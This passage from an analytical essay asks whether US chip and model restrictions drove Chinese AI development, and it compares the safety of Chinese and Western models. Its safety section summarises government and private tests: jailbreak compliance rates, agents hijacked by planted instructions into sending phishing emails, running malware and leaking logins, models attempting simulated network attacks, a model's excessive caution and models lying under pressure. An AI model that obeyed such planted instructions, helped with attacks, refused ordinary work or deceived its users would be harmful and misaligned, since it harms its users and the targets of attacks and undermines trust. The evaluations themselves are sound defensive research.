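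DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts on biosecurity and other subjects before announcing AlphaFold 3, and it could refuse an application for the weights. Chai-1 and Protenix began with non-commercial licences but later adopted one that permits almost any use, and Boltz-1 had such a licence from the start. A dangerous user would have found the replicas easier to get than AlphaFold 3's weights. It is uncertain how much this matters, because predicting a structure is only a small part of making a biological weapon. Many of DeepMind's limits also protected Isomorphic Labs' business, so a replica that dropped them did not necessarily drop a safety measure.

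The replicas are still in use and have successors. The MIT researchers released Boltz-2, again for any use, in June 2025. In the same month, Chai Discovery, which had made its name with an open alternative to a withheld model, announced Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies, but kept its weights private.

### Time, cost and motive

The table counts months from the announcement of the withheld model. Costs are estimates of spending on computing, or of the computing's market value where someone donated it, and exclude salaries.

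| Withheld model | Replica or rival | Months | Cost | Closure a stated motive? | Safeguards against the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | 6 | $50,000 | Yes | Neither had any beyond OpenAI's delay |
| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B (smaller) | 20 | Not known; donated | Yes | Weaker: no control over use |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 23 | $1.7 million | Yes | Approved researchers only, but more toxic output |
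| GPT-3 | BLOOM | 25 | $3.4 million | Yes, with cost and language | Licence limits, but no monitoring |
| DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion | 4½ | $600,000 | Partly | Weaker: removable filter |
| AlphaFold 3 | Chai-1 | 4 | Not known | Partly | Weaker once the licence changed |
| AlphaFold 3 | Protenix | 6 | Not known | Partly | Weaker once the licence changed |
| AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-1 | 6 | Not known | Yes, for commercial use | Weaker: almost any use allowed |

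Replicas appeared soonest for models whose methods were already public or cheap to apply. GPT-3's method was also public, but few groups could afford the computing, and its weights had no open equivalent for almost two years, longer than OpenAI's staff had expected. Frontier models now cost far more to train, so volunteers could not repeat what EleutherAI attempted, but they could adapt the open-weight models that Chinese and other companies publish.

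The cases in the table are also all famous ones. Shevlane names several models that companies withheld with less publicity in 2019 and 2020, partly over worries about misuse, including a Google chatbot, a Microsoft language model with 17 billion parameters and a Facebook program that played poker better than professionals. None attracted a copying effort as prominent as those for GPT-2 and GPT-3, although open models later surpassed the Google and Microsoft models. Leahy wanted to copy GPT-2 in particular because OpenAI had told the public that it might be dangerous.

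## China's exclusion from American chips and models

China is the largest country that the United States has cut off from frontier AI, and its labs build the strongest models outside the United States. If exclusion explains their success, the first link holds in the most important case. But the United States restricted chips long before it restricted any model, and China was keeping foreign chatbots out before most of the American bans began.

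### What the United States withheld, and when

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rule set limits on a chip's computing power and on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections. It could sell the H800 to China until the department tightened the limits in October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* notes that the 2023 rules also covered more chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes.

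American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world and, for the first time, controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. An older rule stayed in force, under which exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even those operating abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*.

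The government also halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for the much more powerful H200 case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions, which include sufficient supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States and safeguards against remote use.

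Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in foreign data centres, but the most recent change tightened the rules again. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a rule, published on 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for advanced chips if they are for a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there were passing them on.

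Restrictions on models came later, mostly from companies. OpenAI never offered its services in China, but many Chinese developers reached its API through intermediaries until July 2024, when OpenAI began blocking traffic from the country. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, continued to serve eligible business customers there. Anthropic also excluded China, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by groups in unsupported countries such as China.

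Anthropic's ban does not seem to have worked well. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Alibaba told its employees in July 2026 to stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer had found code in it that checked whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Alibaba's order suggests that its employees were still using the tool ten months after the ban.

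### China's plans and its own barriers

Anthropic points out that Beijing was planning for technological independence years before the American controls. Its July 2017 national AI plan aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) add in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the Five-Year Plans beginning in 2016 and 2021 both made technological self-reliance a national priority.

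Beijing also kept foreign chatbots out. In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the press reported that Chinese regulators had told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to it. In August 2023, China began requiring a security assessment and official filing for chatbots, and the first approvals went to Chinese companies such as Baidu. Apple, which offers ChatGPT on its phones elsewhere, turned to Alibaba for a Chinese equivalent.

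China barred ChatGPT by its own decision, as Napoleonic France barred British yarn. Chinese companies would therefore have had a market of more than a billion people without legal competition from ChatGPT even if OpenAI had wanted to sell there.

The timing also suggests that the company bans didn't cause Chinese laboratories to build their own models. In 2023, Liang Wenfeng founded the AI company DeepSeek, and Alibaba released its first Qwen models. When OpenAI blocked Chinese traffic in 2024, Chinese providers offered its customers free usage and help with switching, so the immediate effect was to move customers to existing Chinese models. By the time Anthropic extended its ban, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had all published strong open-weight models. The chance that China's leading laboratories would build their own models even with full access to American ones (*p₀*) was therefore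 already close to 1, and a ban could hardly make them more likely to build.

The chip controls are a more plausible cause of change. They predate most of these laboratories, and they withheld the chips needed to build models rather than the finished models.

### What export controls did to Chinese firms

Economists have measured how Chinese firms respond to American export controls, mostly in industries other than AI. They usually compare the change at restricted firms after a rule with the change at similar firms the rule did not affect.

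The strongest evidence that restriction stimulates research comes from a June 2007 US rule on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government first proposed to restrict 77 categories of product, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,382 Chinese firms and compares those that had imported any of the remaining 59 categories with those that had imported only the 18. The restricted firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 per cent, and purchases from other countries did not make up the loss. Their research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent.

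These firms patented more in unrelated fields as well as in the technologies of the controlled goods, so they were doing more than trying to replace those goods. Their Chinese suppliers concentrated on replacement. Suppliers of the controlled goods increased their patent applications in those technologies by 361 per cent, but only from about 0.02 to 0.09 applications a year per supplier.

Both results have weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted firm with a very similar unrestricted one, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so their sample may over-represent suppliers that had done well since then.

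The Entity List is a harsher measure. Exporters need a licence to send American technology to the foreign organisations it names, and the US government usually refuses to grant one. The list had 3 Chinese firms in 1997 and now has more than a thousand Chinese entities.

Studies disagree about how the restrictions affected Chinese firms. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that sanctioned firms did more research relative to their size, while *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no change in the amount they spent on it. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues at the World Bank, 2024) found that sanctioned firms applied for fewer patents. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined company accounts and found that the firms shrank.

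| Study | Sanctioned firms and years | Research spending | Patents | Size and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 182 firms, 2006–21 | – | −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality | – |
| Hu and colleagues | Companies on Chinese stock exchanges, 2013–22 | +16.6% relative to size | Little or negative effect | – |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies on Chinese stock exchanges, 2015–22 | No significant change | – | Assets −6%, subsidies +23% |
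| Albertson and colleagues | 149 firms, 2012–24 | – | – | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36%, no significant change in profit |

Part of the disagreement arises because research intensity is measured as a share of assets, so it can rise when assets fall. If a firm with assets of 100 spends 6 on research, the ratio is 6 per cent. If its assets fall to 94, the ratio rises to about 6.4 per cent without any extra research. Hayakawa and Yang think this explains some earlier findings of higher research intensity, though it cannot account for all of an increase of 16.6 per cent. They also object that the United States tends to sanction productive firms that already receive large subsidies and might have increased their research anyway. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they adjusted for this.

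In Cao and colleagues' study, the whole decline in patents came from firms that had previously collaborated with American inventors, and sanctioned firms without such partners filed somewhat more patents than before. Practical knowledge seems to have mattered, as with the confiscated German patents. Firms with the largest stocks of patents in their industries also lost less, which is a problem for a policy aimed mainly at the leaders.

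The effects may also depend on timing. Yu, Wang and Zhang used data from 2010 to 2017 in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* and found that innovation fell in the short term, while firms' own research spending rose in the long run. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers 2017 to 2022 and reports increases in research and patents, concentrated in firms that faced strong competition.

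Albertson and colleagues had enough data for only 149 of the 1,227 sanctioned Chinese firms they identified, and required at least three years of accounts after the sanction. This excludes firms that failed soon after being sanctioned, which may be why solvency seems unaffected. But a fall in revenue of more than half is large enough to threaten a firm's research budget in the long run, unless someone else pays for the research. Hayakawa and Yang's figure for subsidies suggests that the Chinese government paid for some of it, so the firms' response to sanctions partly reflects government policy.

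Together, the studies support a modest version of the first link. Controls on goods seem to have increased research, particularly among firms that could make substitutes, but sanctions that cut firms off from American partners sometimes reduced their inventions. Few of the firms were AI laboratories, and most of the data come from before October 2022. In January 2025, the United States sanctioned the AI laboratory Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Eighteen months later, its GLM-5.2 model was attracting customers in Silicon Valley because, according to The News International, it came close to the leading American models at a much lower price.

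### Whether scarce chips made DeepSeek efficient

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, made many people think that the chip controls had backfired. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips in less than two months, using 2.79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $5.6 million. The figure covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research, experiments or salaries.

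DeepSeek's engineers developed some of the methods in the report specifically to work around the H800's limits. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each piece of text, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. Chips that hold different parts must constantly exchange data, which the H800 does slowly. The engineers limited how many groups of chips each piece of text could be sent to, set aside part of each chip to manage communication, and scheduled computing and data transfer to overlap. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) treats this as an example of countering restrictions with innovation.

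DeepSeek used other techniques that any laboratory would want. It trained the model largely with less precise numbers, which are quicker to process, and compressed the model's working memory to make it cheaper to run. Google had built mixture-of-experts language models years earlier, when it had no shortage of chips. Costs were falling elsewhere in the industry too. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that running a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024.

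Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them on small devices, relative to researchers elsewhere. This supports the argument that scarcity redirected research, as the cotton shortage redirected British inventors. But Chinese companies also wanted to serve a huge market cheaply, which could have produced the same shift.

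In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because they trained models and used data less efficiently. He also wanted Chinese companies to contribute original research instead of only applying other people's, and this reason for building models did not come from China's exclusion.

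DeepSeek also had good hardware. Liang's hedge fund had acquired about 10,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips before the United States restricted them, and the H800 could legally be sold to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's results therefore show what skilled engineers can do with somewhat worse chips, but they are poor evidence of what those engineers could do if the controls left them with only Chinese ones. In its report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to having used less computing power than the leading closed models, and said it planned to use more.

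### How far Chinese models trail, and why

Most recent estimates put Chinese models between two and nine months behind. The Asia Society's estimate is at the low end, and Nathan Lambert's, which covers open models generally, is at the high end. The research institute Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The News International also put the gap at about seven months in July.

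The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and compare different models. They also mainly cover models that outsiders can use. If American companies keep their strongest models for their own staff or a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the gap between the best models on each side may be wider than estimated.

A shortage of computing power is the most likely reason for the gap, given DeepSeek's explanation. The reason the gap is so small is less clear, but Anthropic's claim about banned chips has some support. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on NVIDIA's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad, but does not describe those signs. If the report is correct, these models are better evidence of weaknesses in the controls than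 of how well China can manage without American chips. The November 2026 rule should provide a better test because it makes foreign data centres harder to use.

### Why Beijing limited purchases of better chips

After January 2026 China could have bought many more American chips than it did. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing allowed in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but only case by case. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, and most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

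Sales then rose briefly. NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser also conclude that a country racing to build the most capable AI at any cost would not turn down the better chip. Their conclusion is less certain because Chinese companies could still train models on H200s abroad while their data centres at home bought from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Beijing may be protecting its chip industry without accepting much delay to its AI models.

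China's self-reliance in chips is therefore partly a choice, but we cannot tell from its behaviour in 2026 what it would have done without US controls. By then Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months. It had also extended the Entity List to sanctioned firms' affiliates in September 2025 and, about six weeks later, suspended the extension for a year in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*. After these reversals, a buyer would expect another cut-off and have more reason to build its own chips, so past restrictions may have strengthened a policy of self-reliance that began without them.

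### Distillation as a form of dependence

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained some. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because the accusers hold the records.

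A laboratory that distils a foreign model keeps the resulting weights, but its next improvement may depend on access to the next American release. It also avoids some of the work of discovering how to produce a new ability, so it makes more progress than it could alone.

Distillation cannot explain all of Chinese laboratories' progress. They still need chips, data and engineers to train a model that can learn from the outputs of American models, and DeepSeek has published new methods of its own. If American companies find a way to stop distillation and the gap between American and Chinese models then widens, that would suggest Chinese laboratories had relied heavily on it.

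### Who has switched to Chinese models

Graylin and Rosenwasser quote two OpenRouter figures, and the one for late 2024, under 2 per cent, is a share of the platform's total traffic. In December 2025 OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In that study, Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2 per cent of weekly traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13 per cent over the year.

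The 2026 figure of roughly 61 per cent covers only the most popular models. Press reports that February gave the same figure for the ten most used models in a single week. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models, so the Chinese share of all its traffic could have been considerably lower, although that share had clearly grown.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and OpenRouter's figures include none of that use. The figures measure tokens instead of spending, which gives a larger share to cheap models that people use for long tasks.

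Chinese developers have a smaller lead in downloads. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that they accounted for 17.1 per cent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, against 15.8 per cent for American developers. The count excludes closed models, and automated systems can download the same file many times. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models at similar rates, but that the models hardly ever appear in American patents. Jin's team suspects that companies use the models but leave them out of patents for legal and political reasons.

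The larger problem for the first link is that these users include North Americans, who chose Chinese models even though they could buy any American model on general sale. Nearly half the spending on OpenRouter came from North America.

Jin and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of exclusion. They counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a software project in order to change it, around major American policy announcements. Forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 a week per project, against 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference is small, about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks. It was largest around the chip controls. Other events around the time of the announcements could have contributed to the difference.

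Exclusion may also have increased the supply of open models by giving Chinese companies a reason to publish their weights. Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which had been partly open, both became more open as the controls tightened. But Jin and colleagues note that the Chinese and American governments had both encouraged open-source AI before the chip controls. Publishing weights also made commercial sense for a Chinese company that wanted foreign customers, because many of them would run a Chinese model on their own computers but would not send their data to China.

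## How safe the Chinese open-weight models are

The most capable open-weight models now come from China, and testers have repeatedly found that these models help with harmful requests more readily than the best American models do. This fits the claim that excluded developers have weaker safety norms, but the difference could also come from publishing the weights, Chinese regulation, or the companies' own priorities.

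### What government testers found

The most detailed tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

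CAISI also tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sorting a user's email. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

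Later Chinese models did better on some of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI picked the best attack for each model on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, so a lucky choice of attack could not distort the result. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This search covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

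GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American models.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 was much less capable than the best American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the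 American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and GLM-5.2 averaged only 11 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks would usually be harder to attack. Even so, weak safeguards matter more as each release becomes more capable.

CAISI's (2026) first evaluation of DeepSeek's newer model, V4 Pro, covered only capability and cost. CAISI later tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, with DeepSeek V4 included for comparison, and V4 answered the sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, found that low-skilled attackers could get round V4 Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time in tests covering cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak already public for DeepSeek's previous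 model still worked on V4 Pro, which suggests that the company had not fixed a known weakness. UK AISI also reports that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models, although V4 Pro occasionally refused.

### Who the testers are and what they compared

CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its evaluations. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on China, and the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". American companies have an interest too. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage.

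These interests don't make the results wrong. CAISI reported GLM-5.2's good performance against hijacking as well as its failures, and the British institute and private researchers have found similar weaknesses. The choice of comparison models is a bigger problem for judging whether exclusion weakens safety. In both the DeepSeek and the GLM-5.2 tests, every American comparison model came from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades in the best-known index of AI safety practices. Comparing a Chinese laboratory with these two cannot show whether it is less careful than a typical developer that wasn't excluded.

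CAISI also tested the models' safeguards under different conditions. In its tests of GLM-5.2, it ran the American models with the extra filters that their developers provide to the public, and the Chinese models as bare downloaded weights. This is a reasonable test of what users get if they host the Chinese models themselves and use the American ones through their developers. It is a poorer test of what customers get from Z.ai's own API, which CAISI did not use and which may have other safeguards.

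### Open weights and nationality

Once the weights are public, a developer of any nationality can no longer monitor, filter or ban users. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps after release, but UK AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo this training. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

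Tests that include Western open-weight models suggest that openness accounts for much of the gap. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek R1, which blocked none, according to Fortune (2025). In the same test, OpenAI's closed o1-preview gave harmful answers 26 per cent of the time, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B did so 96 per cent of the time.

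Later that year Cisco tested eight open-weight models from Chinese, American and French developers and found all of them vulnerable to attacks (*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, 2025). In longer conversations, the attacks succeeded about 26 per cent of the time against a small Google model and 93 per cent against Large 2, from the French company Mistral. The most vulnerable model came from a country that had full access to American AI. Cisco sells AI security products and so gains from finding that models need protection, but this does not explain why a French model did worst.

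Open-weight developers can still choose to be careful. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 per cent of jailbroken requests, and the models CAISI compared included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if someone trained it for misuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) concluded that it would add little to the biological risk from existing open models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had more money than most Chinese laboratories and was keeping its best models closed, so delaying or cancelling the release would have hurt it less.

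### What Chinese law asks for

Chinese companies face rules that are in some ways stricter than American ones. A company must complete the security assessment and filing before public release, and the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can fine, suspend or blacklist it. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that these rules undermine American laboratories' old excuse that they could not slow down because China would not.

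But the assessment mainly concerns content. Its method comes from a national standard that is voluntary on paper but that regulators use to judge compliance. The 2024 document on which the standard builds listed 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy, and required a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. (The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology.)

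A model can follow political rules closely and still help with dangerous requests. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese but 7 per cent in English. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. R1-0528 also responded to 94 per cent of malicious requests under a jailbreak.

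The filing rule also covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. Model weights downloaded abroad may have passed the assessment, but the law does not require it. Other Chinese rules protect the public in ways that some Western companies do not. For example, Chinese developers must label AI-generated text and images, while the Future of Life Institute found no watermarking of text by Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral.

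China's government has begun to address catastrophic risks, mostly through guidance. Its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular safety testing and advises developers to check whether people could lose control of their models. A draft Shanghai standard, also non-binding, lists dangerous abilities such as deception, self-replication and help with chemical weapons, but its section on high-risk abilities requires tests only for help with cyberattacks.

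Chinese researchers can already test for these dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines", beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which a model should never cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. A Chinese company could therefore find a framework for catastrophic risk without American help.

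### Developers that nobody excluded

Chinese companies publish little about their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of those models, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. The count also covers more than five years of releases, so it is a poor measure of how a company treats its current flagship. Without a similar count for Western companies, we cannot tell how unusual the Chinese record is.

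The Future of Life Institute's index allows a wider comparison. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The overall score is on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table also gives two sets of test results from the index. Stanford's HELM Safety covers harms such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and the Center for AI Safety's tests include hijacking, dangerous virology questions and lying.

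| Company | Country | Overall score | Flagship weights public? | Stanford tests (higher is safer) | Center for AI Safety tests (lower is safer) | Published safety framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | No | 0.96 | 34.8 | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | No | 0.97 | 42.3 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK/US | 2.01 | No | 0.87 | 57.7 | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | No | – | – | Yes |
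| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | Yes | 0.81 | 54.5 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No | 0.98 | 56.3 | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | No | 0.87 | 47.1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | Yes | 0.80 | 60.2 | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | Yes | 0.67 | 69.3 | No |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 overall. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which could all buy American chips and use American models, average 0.77. The three leaders score much higher than the Chinese companies, but also much higher than everyone else. Mistral has the lowest score, which would be unexpected if exclusion were the main reason for poor safety practices.

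Chinese companies also differ from one another. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all faced the same American chip controls, yet their results on the Stanford tests range from 0.80 to 0.98. Alibaba's closed flagship had the best result of any company tested, while the three models with public weights had the worst results. Closed models may have filters that the weights alone lack, but the results again suggest that openness explains the differences better than nationality does.

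But on another test in the index, based on government regulations and company policies, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had the highest score, 0.94. Excessive caution may explain part of that score, since the model scored only 0.46 on a test of whether it balances helpfulness with avoiding harm. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, GLM-5.1 did slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and far better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

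CAISI's choice of comparison models makes a large difference on the virology test. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42 per cent of the hazardous questions, Grok 4.3 from xAI 44 per cent, and GPT-5.5 84 per cent. The Chinese models answered at least 98 per cent, but so did Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral's model, so a comparison between GLM and Gemini would have shown hardly any gap.

The Chinese companies' safety practices are a clearer weakness, though Mistral shares most of the same gaps. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the institute found no public mention of such testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. None of the four has published a full safety framework. The American companies have, but reviewers found that nothing in xAI's framework connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release.

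The index partly measures how much companies disclose and whether they take part in voluntary schemes. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation, including reporting to the G7, signing a European Union code, answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Chinese companies may have less reason to join Western schemes, so the index may understate how careful they are about safety.

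### The leaders' own standards

The leading companies are also a shifting benchmark. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

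This is roughly what race models predict when a leader's advantage shrinks, but competition from Chinese companies can explain only part of it. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. The leading American companies were much closer to each other, so they would have had strong reasons to watch each other even without Chinese developers.

Outside reviewers also disagree with the leaders about how much their safety work proves. In October 2026 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of its safeguards or training. It judged Anthropic's risk report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment.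 METR could reach this view partly because Anthropic had published a detailed report and shown METR examples withheld from the public. The Chinese developers in the index have published no full framework that an outsider could criticise in the same way.

### Z.ai before and after the Entity List

Z.ai's case comes closest to a before-and-after test of exclusion. In May 2024, under its old name, Zhipu AI, it was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which levels of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below them. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, about four weeks before the Paris summit.

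Before the listing, the company published some safety results, but far less than it had promised. Its June 2024 technical report on the GLM-4 models included scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on topics such as bias, privacy and physical health. In December 2024 it joined 16 other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, in making domestic safety commitments. The companies promised safety teams, testing by people who try to make models misbehave, and more transparency, but did not promise to set limits on intolerable risk.

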